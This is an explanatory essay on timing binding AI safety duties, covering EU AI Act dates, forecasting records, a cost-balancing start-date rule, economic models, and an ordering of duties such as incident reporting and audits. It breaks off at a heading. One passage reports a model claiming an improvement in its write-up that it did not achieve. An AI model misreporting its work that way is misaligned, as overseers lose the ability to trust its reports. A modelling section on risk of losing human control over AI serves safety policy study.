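# How to phase in binding AI safety duties when capabilities may arrive early

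## Why safety duties start in stages, and how a timetable can fail

The duties in an AI safety law seldom all bind companies from the day the law enters into force. They start at different dates, some of them years later. This timetable is called a *phase-in*, and the day a duty starts to bind is its *application date*. Governments have long used phase-ins for costly rules on pollution and banks. Phase-ins are harder to design for AI because legislators set the dates in advance but can't control how fast AI models' abilities grow, and forecasters have often misjudged that pace. A model may become able to help a novice make a biological weapon, or to break into computer networks by itself, months before the duty covering that danger applies.

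### What makes a duty binding

A binding safety duty is something an AI company must do by law or face a penalty. The mildest duties concern information. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US law on the safety of *frontier* AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, as Fisher Phillips, another law firm, explains in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws on the same themes, which the American Enterprise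 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

Other duties demand more of a company. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risks of those models and protect them with cybersecurity measures. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives the full list. A law can also require an outside audit, in which an independent firm checks whether the developer follows its own safety rules. The heaviest duty is to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. This is still a proposal in the United States, where Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a licensing system, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

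A company can promise most of these things without any law, typically in a document setting out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company can rewrite this voluntary framework when it likes, and no regulator can fine it for falling short. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at AI companies, called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to protect the public sufficiently.

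Binding duties and voluntary commitments are easy to confuse because laws borrow from voluntary practice. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, SB 53 makes publishing a framework a legal duty with civil penalties. In the EU, a company may choose whether to sign the code of practice for advanced models, but the duties that the code helps it meet are compulsory. A deadline does not make a commitment binding. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, but that date rests on voluntary commitments, so a company that misses it breaks no law.

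### Why legislators wait

The simplest reason to delay a duty is *lead time*, the months a company or regulator needs to prepare to meet or enforce it. The time needed depends heavily on the duty. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it, which was feasible because it mostly requires developers to write things down and report them. An earlier version of the bill also required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, a lead time of more than four years. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the audits were delayed because the AI audit industry was still young and had to grow to meet the demand. The final law does not include the audit duty.

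Legislators also wait for standards. According to the European Commission, the AI Act sets the results companies must achieve and leaves the technical solutions to industry standards and codes of practice. For instance, a company selling software that ranks job applicants must have a risk management system, keep logs, use good-quality data and provide for human oversight. Until a standard specifies details such as how good the data must be or how much oversight is enough, the company has to guess.

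Legislators may also aim the early rules at the wrong thing. The AI Act's first draft did not cover general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots, and legislators added them after generative AI had spread, as legal scholar Nathalie Smuha recounts in her note on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Starting in stages lets legislators correct such mistakes before the whole law binds. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, legislators reasoned that experience with the parts that already apply could inform the parts still to come. This is a good argument for starting some duties early but a weaker one for postponing all of them, since nobody gains experience of a duty that has not begun.

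### The EU AI Act's original timetable

The AI Act has an unusually complete phase-in, and two of its terms matter for the dates. A *general-purpose AI model* can perform many kinds of task, as a large language model can. A *high-risk AI system* is AI used for a sensitive purpose that the Act lists, such as hiring, or in a product that other EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

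The dates below are the original ones, from the first edition of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The reasons come from Recital 179, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act.

| Date | Months after entry into force | What starts | Legislators' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | 0 | The Act enters into force | |
| 2 February 2025 | 6 | Prohibitions, for example on social scoring | The risk is unacceptable |
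| 2 August 2025 | 12 | Duties for general-purpose models; supervisory bodies; rules on penalties | These models advance and spread rapidly; institutions must work before the main duties start |
| 2 August 2026 | 24 | Most high-risk duties; transparency rules | The Act's general application date |
| 2 August 2027 | 36 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | None given |

In July 2026 the EU moved the two start dates for its high-risk AI rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The current edition of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

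The prohibitions started six months before member states had to name the authorities that would enforce them. In Recital 179, the legislators accepted that the prohibitions would have their full effect only with enforcement, but expected them to affect other proceedings, such as civil lawsuits, before then.

The duties for general-purpose models have a similar gap. They bound companies from August 2025, but under the original wording of Article 113, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, fines on the providers of these models did not start then. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. They include demanding access to a model, fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and having a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. During the year in between, the Commission's AI Office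 received information from developers and discussed compliance with them. A company may therefore have to comply with a duty well before anyone can punish it for failing to.

### The devices in a timetable

Suppose a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen appears in March, and the duty to test for that ability starts the following January. Those ten months are the *uncovered period*, the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the day the duty meant to address it becomes binding. Most of the measures below are meant to shorten this period or to keep a duty from starting before it is ready to be applied.

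A timetable can include movable dates. An *accelerating trigger* brings an application date forward when a stated event or finding occurs. For example, a law might require outside audits from 2030, or from 90 days after the regulator finds that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, if that is sooner. A *readiness condition* holds a date back until something is available. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the 2026 changes, used one to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools.

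A readiness condition alone could postpone a duty forever, since the standard may never come. Drafters can cap the wait with a *long-stop date*, the latest date on which the duty can start, such as "six months after the standard appears, and in any case on 1 January 2029". A *statutory default*, which US lawyers call a *hammer*, is harsher. It is a strict rule in the law itself that applies automatically if the regulator misses its deadline. For example, if the regulator has issued no testing standard by July, no company may release a new frontier model until it issues one. Industry too then has a reason to want the standard finished, because the default is stricter than the ordinary duty that a long-stop date would start.

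A *review clause* requires a body to re-examine a law or its timetable at set times. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must assess every year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changing, and must report on the Act as a whole by August 2029. Changing the timetable takes a further step. *Grandfathering* exempts what already exists from a new rule, temporarily or permanently. The Act's prohibitions apply to existing systems as well as new ones, but according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, two years longer than new ones.

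Thresholds determine which models a duty covers, and they also affect timing, because a duty can start to apply years before the first model crosses its threshold. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability, such as a score on a hacking test, at which further duties apply. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used in training, counted in operations, and California's is 10^26. Article 51 of the AI Act combines the two. Its legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure based on its capabilities.

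### Starting too late and starting too early

A timetable can fail by starting a duty after the danger has arrived. In its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the EU prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, often known as "nudification" apps. It explained that these systems had come into widespread use since it adopted the Act in June 2024. The prohibition began to apply on 2 December 2026, so by the EU's account the gap lasted at most about two and a half years.

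Timing was only part of the problem in this case. The original Act did not explicitly prohibit these apps, so there was no such ban to start sooner, and the European Union acknowledged that the conduct may also break other laws, including criminal law. The timetable accounts for the last part of the gap. The EU published the prohibition on 24 July 2026, and legislators chose to give a little over four months of lead time before it applied in December.

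A gap before safety duties take effect could be harder to repair for frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, and that models can spread rapidly once developers release them. If a company has published a model for anyone to download, a testing duty that starts the next year will not remove the copies people already have.

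The opposite failure is to start a duty before anyone can comply with it usefully. Suppose a law required audits from next month, but no audit firm knew how to test a frontier model and there was no standard for what to look for. Companies would pay for audit reports that didn't improve safety. Some might hold back harmless products, and the regulator would struggle to tell which companies were being careful.

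The European Commission feared something like this for the high-risk duties. Its 2025 consultations found that member states were late in naming authorities and the bodies that assess products, and that standards were missing. It warned of higher costs and slower innovation. The EU's legislators agreed in 2026 that these delays had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The point deserves to be taken seriously, but the evidence covers only preparation. The high-risk duties had not yet started, so nobody had seen what companies would do without standards, and the Commission was arguing for its own amendment.

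Delaying a duty so that it doesn't start too early tends to make it more likely to start too late, and vice versa. A company facing a premature duty knows what compliance will cost and can tell legislators. People left exposed by a late duty often don't know they are, and if no harm occurs before the duty starts, there is nothing to count. Legislators will therefore probably hear more about duties that start too early, whether or not those do more damage.

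### Why compare AI with pollution and banking

AI law is too new to have much of a track record. The first US frontier safety law took effect only in January 2026, and the EU's high-risk duties have yet to begin. Environmental and banking law have used phase-ins for decades, and legislators have postponed some and tightened others.

They also involved the most similar kind of decision. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, although the industry protested that it had no proven technology to do it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from many countries, agreed that banks must hold more capital against losses. It phased in the new requirements from 2013 to 2019, while economists disagreed about how far they would slow lending. In both fields, legislators or supervisors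 imposed costly duties despite scientific or economic uncertainty and well-organised opposition. The match on opposition is imperfect, because OpenAI, a leading developer, asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

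A more serious limit of the older cases is that AI changes over months, while pollution and bank capital change over years. Old cars leave the road slowly, so a regulator who postpones an exhaust standard by a year faces much the same problem a year later. The 24 months between the AI Act's entry into force and its original date for most high-risk duties were long enough for several generations of models. The older cases are therefore better evidence of how companies, regulators and legislatures behave as a deadline approaches than of how many months an AI deadline should allow.

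## Deciding how early a duty should start

How long a timetable should allow depends on when the dangerous capability will arrive, but legislators have to pick a date without knowing that. A law that requires audits from 2030 makes sense only if models that need auditing probably won't arrive much before then, or if lead times mean no one could carry out the audits sooner. Judging the first condition requires forecasts, so the record of past forecasts matters.

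### How good the forecasts have been

In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems. Models had reached 94% by September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports several other misses in the same direction, even though Todd had been more optimistic than most. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, but models scored 53% at the end of 2025.

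Todd also scored other groups' forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best track records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI researchers underestimated it too. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open maths problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about timing. Todd estimates that the things they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

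However, some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey answers with results for that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one clear miss was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This miss matters for safety law because hacking is one of the abilities legislators worry about, but it is only one benchmark. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey, in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years after the survey, it judged the predictions "just right" overall.

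Progress can also fall short where many people expect it. AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, and a legislator might well want a duty for that ability, because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. It compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5 achieved no improvement, although it reported one in its write-up.

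Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result with a different test, according to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). They gave AI agents six days and the central questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' versions scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

A duty that assumed automated AI research by autumn 2026 would therefore have started early, though perhaps not by much. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and say that models now score far better than they would have a year ago. GPT-5.6 Sol could not invent a good training method, but it did carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model when given a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

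Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, are even less reliable. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rate specific dates as a weak signal, because nobody has a track record of predicting this and the answers depend heavily on assumptions. They put more trust in the direction of change. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In one large survey, the median moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, within a year. Individual forecasters sometimes move the other way, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, whose forecast has gone from about 2027 to about 2030.

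A single predicted year is therefore a poor basis for a start date. For each dangerous capability, a drafter needs a range of years when it might arrive, with probabilities, and a way to choose a start date from that range.

### The basic rule

Suppose a duty costs *k* for every month it is in force before the capability arrives, including companies' compliance spending and the value of products they delay or drop. Suppose too that *h* is the harm the duty would have prevented in each month between the capability's arrival and the duty's start.

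Now consider moving the start date back by one month. If the capability has not arrived by then, the delay saves *k*. If it has, the delay costs *h*. Write F(s) for the probability that the capability arrives before month *s*. On average the extra month saves k × (1 − F(s)) and costs h × F(s). Waiting pays as long as the saving is larger, so the expected cost is lowest where the two are equal, which is where

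F(s) = k / (k + h).

Calculus gives the same result. If T is the month of arrival, the expected cost is k × E[max(T − s, 0)] + h × E[max(s − T, 0)]. Its slope is h × F(s) − k × (1 − F(s)), which never falls as s increases, so the point where the slope is zero is a minimum. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come.

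If starting a month too early is as bad as starting a month too late, k/(k + h) is one half, and the duty should start at the median arrival date. If a month too late is nine times as bad as a month too early, the ratio is one tenth, and the duty should start when there is a 90% chance that the capability has not yet arrived.

Calculating a start month requires an assumption about the shape of the forecast. The simplest is an exponential distribution, in which the chance of arrival in the coming month stays constant until the capability arrives. With a median of 24 months, the chance of arrival by month s is F(s) = 1 − 2^(−s/24), and the best start date is 24 × log2(1 + k/h). If k and h are equal, the duty should start at month 24. If h = 9k, it should start at about month 3.6. If the duty starts at month 36, there is a 65% chance that the capability will arrive first.

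The table shows four start dates, counted in months from the day the law passes. Costs are in units of *k*, the cost of each month the duty is in force before anyone needs it.

| Start month | Chance that the capability arrives first | Average uncovered months | Average months in force too early | Expected cost if h = k | Expected cost if h = 9k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
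| 3.6 | 10% | 0.2 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| 24 | 50% | 6.7 | 17.3 | 24.0 | 77.5 |
| 36 | 65% | 13.6 | 12.2 | 25.9 | 134.8 |

If a month of lateness is as bad as a month of earliness, starting in month 3.6 gives a loss of 31.3, compared with 24.0 for starting in month 24. If a late month is nine times as bad as an early one, starting in month 24 gives a loss of 77.5, compared with 32.8 for starting in month 3.6. So if lateness is between one and nine times as bad as earliness, starting early risks less. Outside that range, starting early may not risk less; if an early month were nine times as bad as a late one, the best start would be around month 80.

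When a late start would do serious harm, the early end of the forecast matters more than the median. Suppose forecasters still give a median of 24 months but expect arrival to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, which puts the chance of arrival in the first year at only about 2%. With h = 9k, the best start moves from month 3.6 to month 16. A 36-month timetable looks even worse than before, because there is a 98% chance that the capability arrives first. Drafters should therefore ask forecasters for the date by which they see a 10% chance of arrival, as well as their best guess.

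They should also check how the risk changes if the forecasters are wrong. With an exponential forecast, a true median of 12 months raises the chance that the capability will arrive before a 36-month timetable ends to 88%. A true median of 48 months lowers it to 41%, which is still high for a serious danger.

The time companies need to prepare limits how early a duty can start. If they need nine months, a best start of month 3.6 means starting as soon as they can be ready.

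### What the rule leaves out

The cost *h* is the product of three guesses: the chance of serious harm in a month, the size of the harm, and the share of it that the duty would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that each uncovered month carries a 0.5% chance of an incident costing $10 billion, so the expected harm is $50 million a month. A duty that would prevent a fifth of that is worth $10 million a month. If compliance costs $2 million a month, *h* is five times *k* and the duty should start in month 6.3. A badly aimed duty that would prevent only a fiftieth of the harm is worth $1 million a month and should start in month 38.

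Danger alone does not justify starting a duty early, because the duty also has to work. Legislators who can't yet tell what the dangerous product will look like have a reason to wait, or at least to start with duties that don't depend on knowing that. The AI Act's drafters were in this position before chatbots spread.

Compliance costs also don't build up evenly from month to month. Much of the spending comes at the start, when a company hires testers and sets up its systems, and starting a month earlier adds little to it. Harm may grow faster over time as more people get hold of a model. The reasoning behind the rule still applies, since a drafter can compare, at each date, the compliance costs that one more month of waiting would save with the harm it would add. But *k* and *h* are no longer fixed, so the simple formula can't be used.

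Irreversible harm is a bigger problem. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. A society can develop the land next year but can't restore it afterwards. They showed that if better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called *option value*, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. A company that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download makes a similarly irreversible choice on everyone's behalf.

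But regulation can be hard to undo as well. Robert Pindyck, another economist, pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Lasting pollution is a reason to act early, but firms can't recover the money they spend preventing it if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait. For AI, the balance depends on the duty. Reporting test results requires very little unrecoverable spending, so the option value of waiting is small. Much more is needed to build a licensing agency and a business that depends on its approvals.

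Even the prospect of a rule can discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. Patents are a rough measure of innovation and don't show whether patients ended up worse off, but a fall of that size suggests that *k* can be large.

The other reason to wait is that people may know more later. Formal models help show how much weight this deserves, which depends on where the knowledge comes from.

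### Learning while the technology spreads

The basic rule treats the forecast as fixed. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) instead models a society that learns over time. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may at some point prove disastrous, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back.

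As long as no disaster happens, people grow more confident that none will. The odds of an eventual disaster shrink at a rate λ, the rate at which the disaster would strike if one were coming. If people initially think the chance of disaster is 20%, and λ is 0.5 a year, they should think it is about 8% after two years without a disaster. A sector should adopt the technology once the gain from using it exceeds the expected loss, which is the current chance that the disaster strikes, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times what it would then lose.

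Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly, in the least dangerous sectors, and speed up only when people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. They also find that adoption should generally be slower when the technology improves faster, provided the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's abilities. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it also makes the long-run benefits so large that a short delay reduces them only slightly.

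Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes tailored to each sector can produce the best path for adopting a technology. Where regulators can't tailor taxes, they can still improve matters by prohibiting the technology in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the risk is low enough. This approach starts with the strictest rules and loosens them later, which is nearly the reverse of an ordinary phase-in, where companies are free at first and the rules tighten over time.

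The result depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans instead assumes that regulators learn about harms from real-world use. He finds that faster adoption is then generally better, because problems come to light sooner and regulators can react to them. In related work, Gans finds that holding companies liable after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

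Both assumptions fit some harms. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants does so thousands of times, which lets regulators learn from its use, and courts can compensate the people it rejected. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may cause no harm for years and then cause an enormous amount. Regulators would learn little from the years without harm, and no company could pay for the damage. Gans's case for speed is much stronger for the first kind of harm than for the second.

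### Limits that move with the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone learns the same things at the same time, but in practice a developer usually knows more about its models than the regulator does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy that gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns in private.

They find that a simple rule is enough. The company pays a fixed fee to take part, then pays nothing extra for research and development up to a limit it may not exceed. A company that gets bad news before reaching the limit has good reason to stop, and the regulator would want it to. The limit is needed for a company that sees no disaster, because it may grow slightly more optimistic with each step and keep going when the regulator, given the same evidence, would stop. A tax on each step doesn't reliably prevent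 this, and in the worst case the loss has no bound.

A fixed limit would eventually hold back a safe technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that if the regulator is also learning, the best guarantee comes from a limit that changes with the regulator's own beliefs. A company's private confidence that its product is safe should not change the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's newer model covers both sources of knowledge in Gans's dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman, so a company learns both by scaling up the technology and by letting time pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows that the best guarantee then comes from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how much the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. It also shows that, of the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon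 halfway. This matters for a timetable because companies prepare less seriously for dates they expect the regulator to drop.

These results favour setting a limit at the start and adjusting it as evidence comes in, rather than leaving companies unrestricted until a fixed date. They don't directly justify early audits or reporting, because Koh and Sanguanmoo model a cap on the technology itself. They also assume that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly. A policy that guards against the worst case may also perform considerably worse on average. Before moving a limit, the regulator needs something trustworthy to measure, and finding it is a separate problem.

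### Whether safety and speed can both be promised

Legislators who worry about dangerous models often worry about foreign rivals too, and want to limit both risk and delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no advance in AI by more than a set number of months. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

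Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger of every later model. Gan bases the numbers on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay.

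In this scenario, without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Getting it under the ceiling means halving the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the scenario implies and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. Safety research could therefore still succeed in time if its productivity were as low as 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the level the scenario implies. If the regulator can't rule out a productivity lower than that, no policy lets it make both promises.

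A productivity above 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because a company that works only on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work. The company puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then follows its original development schedule, one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety.

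This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. At 0.69, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

The inputs are judgments, as Gan says, so the percentages illustrate the model and aren't predictions. Gan notes that other forecasters put the danger much lower, at 25% or at 5 to 10%. The two productivity figures stay the same at these lower estimates only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The model also assumes that the company complies and that somebody can measure the monthly risk of catastrophe, which no one can currently do.

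Gan's results on timing are still useful. In the full-speed scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. If that is roughly right, a duty that starts slightly late could miss most of the danger it was meant to address, and assuming a constant *h* is badly misleading.

Gan also compares different start dates for a one-year pause in which the company moves its research effort to safety. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, starting at once is best. If safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, and half of what the company learned early on stops being useful, it is better to wait until month 9.2. Even then, waiting cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, only about three more than the 44.8 from starting at once.

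Slowing down can backfire, however. In Gan's scenario, a rule that reserves computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points if safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends longer operating each dangerous model. Badly aimed duties can therefore do harm as well as cost money.

### Whether to plan for the shorter timeline

The main argument for planning on the shorter plausible timeline is that starting a duty too late is worse than starting it too early. If each month late is several times as bad as each month early, the duty should start well before the median forecast date, and the recent record suggests that the median itself may be too late. Sarma and colleagues add that, in other kinds of planning, preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that are also useful in easier ones.

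A date that is too early is also easier to correct than one that is too late. The EU postponed its main high-risk duties in July 2026, less than a month before they were due to start. A legislature that finds its date is too late can't fix the mistake as quickly, because the capability has already arrived and companies still need time to prepare.

The best case against planning this way is that nobody has measured *h* or *k*. Anyone can make *h* as big as they like by imagining a large enough catastrophe, and the formula will then support starting almost any duty immediately. Duties will also start early most of the time. In the example with h = 9k, the duty starts before the capability in nine cases out of ten, and on average it is in force for about 31 months before anyone needs it. During those months, companies may hold back products that would have helped people, under rules that legislators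 wrote when they knew least about the danger. If the capability keeps failing to appear, the public may stop believing the warnings.

These are good reasons not to start every duty early. They apply most strongly to duties that are expensive, hard to reverse, or unclear in their target, and much less to a cheap duty to report and test, which gives regulators information they would otherwise lack. The shorter timeline is better for planning such reporting and testing duties, but a high *k* could justify starting a licensing system later even if the forecast is short.

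The rule can also partly answer the objection about unmeasured costs if we start with a proposed date and work out what would justify it. Under the same 24-month exponential forecast, starting a duty in month 12 is right if each month of starting late is about 2.4 times as bad as a month of starting early. Starting in month 36 is right only if each month of starting early is about 1.8 times as bad as a month of starting late. Anyone who proposes 36 months should be able to explain why compliance would be that costly relative to the harm, or why they expect the capability to take longer to arrive.

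## Choosing which duties come first

The start-date rule works on one duty at a time, but a safety law usually contains several, and they differ in what they cost and how much harm they prevent. Some also depend on others. For instance, an auditor can do little until the developer has written down the safety rules it claims to follow. A drafter therefore has to put the duties in order as well as pick dates.

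### Four tests

Choosing which duties come first starts with each duty's lead time, which sets the earliest workable date. Preparation for duties with long lead times should still start early. If audit firms need two years to learn how to test frontier models, they should begin when the law passes.

The next consideration is how much the duty would waste if the danger never arrives. If it would waste little, the duty can start as soon as everyone is ready.

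Some duties are worth starting early for the information they produce. Suppose that once a danger has arrived, outside audits prevent $10 million of expected harm a month if auditors know how earlier models failed, and $5 million if they don't. Collecting incident reports for a year beforehand costs $500,000 a month, or $6 million in total. After about five weeks of audits, the extra harm prevented would exceed the cost of the reports, even if the reports prevented no harm directly.

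The last test is whether anyone could undo the harm that might happen before the duty starts. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) similarly recommends that governments sort their own uses of AI partly by how reversible the errors are.

These tests can conflict, so the order in which a drafter applies them matters. The drafter starts with lead times, which rule out dates nobody could meet. Every duty that is cheap to comply with then takes effect on the earliest feasible date. Each expensive duty takes effect after the duties that supply the information it needs, unless it prevents irreversible harm. In that case it should start earlier, even if the information is incomplete.

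In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use related criteria to rank what governments need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They favour measures that help in many possible futures, and cheap protection against the worst ones. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most decision rules. When they counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, and containing a model's deployment came top with 32%. They rated only 13 of 65 measures, at most twice each, so the numbers are illustrative. Even so, the legal duties that are useful most often may likewise not be the ones that prevent a disaster.

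### Seven duties in order

The lead times in this table are rough estimates, based on existing laws where possible. The other entries are judgments. Duties with the same number can start together.

| Duty | Lead time | Cost if the danger never comes | Information for later duties | Can anyone undo the harm if the duty is missing? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | 0–3 months | Very low | High: what companies leave out of their reports | Often not, if staff stay silent about a serious danger | 1 |
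| Registration | 2–3 months | Very low | High: whom to supervise | Mostly: a company can register late | 1 |
| Incident reporting | About 3 months | Low | High: how models fail | Partly: repeated accidents may do lasting damage | 1 |
| Published safety framework | 3–6 months | Low | High: what an auditor should check | Mostly | 2 |
| Model security | 3–6 months for basic measures, over a year for strong ones | Medium | Low | No: stolen copies stay in circulation | 2 for basic measures, 3 for strong ones |
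| Outside audit | 1–2 years | Medium | High: whether a company's tests are reliable | Depends on what the audit would have caught | 4 |
| Permission before training or release | 2 years or more | High | Medium | Not if the model is published or causes a catastrophe | 5 |

Whistleblower protection can start almost at once, because a ban on punishing employees who report dangers requires no new system. A company that never punishes such employees spends almost nothing to comply. The protection also makes the other early duties more reliable, since they all depend on companies telling the truth about themselves.

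Registration is nearly as quick. New York opened its portal for large frontier developers on 10 November 2026 and gave them until 1 January to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Newsom, makes the case for early incident reporting. It points out that even perfect safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to learn what goes wrong in practice. Agencies could often act on the reports with powers they already have, and the reports would show where they need new ones.

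Model security is the main exception to putting information first. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A company cannot recall stolen weights, and other industries already use the basic methods for protecting them. Bot Mutiny explains that New York treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A report at that stage may help a regulator prevent another theft, but it cannot undo the first. Security spending is also less likely to be wasted than other safety spending, because it protects a company's trade secrets even if its models turn out to be harmless.

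The duty to get a regulator's permission is the hardest to schedule. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to start it early, but its cost, lead time and need for information are reasons to wait. A regulator that can't yet tell a dangerous model from a safe one will either approve nearly everything or hold back products that would have helped people.

A licensing duty's effect also depends on whether companies need permission to train a model or only to release it. A regulator can test a finished model before release, but before training it has to judge a model that does not exist yet. Still, only the earlier check could prevent a company from creating a model that is dangerous even inside its own laboratory. A legislature can reduce the conflict between acting early and having good tests by setting up and staffing the licensing office early, but delaying the duty until the tests are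 good enough or a model proves dangerous.

### How Basel III ordered its requirements

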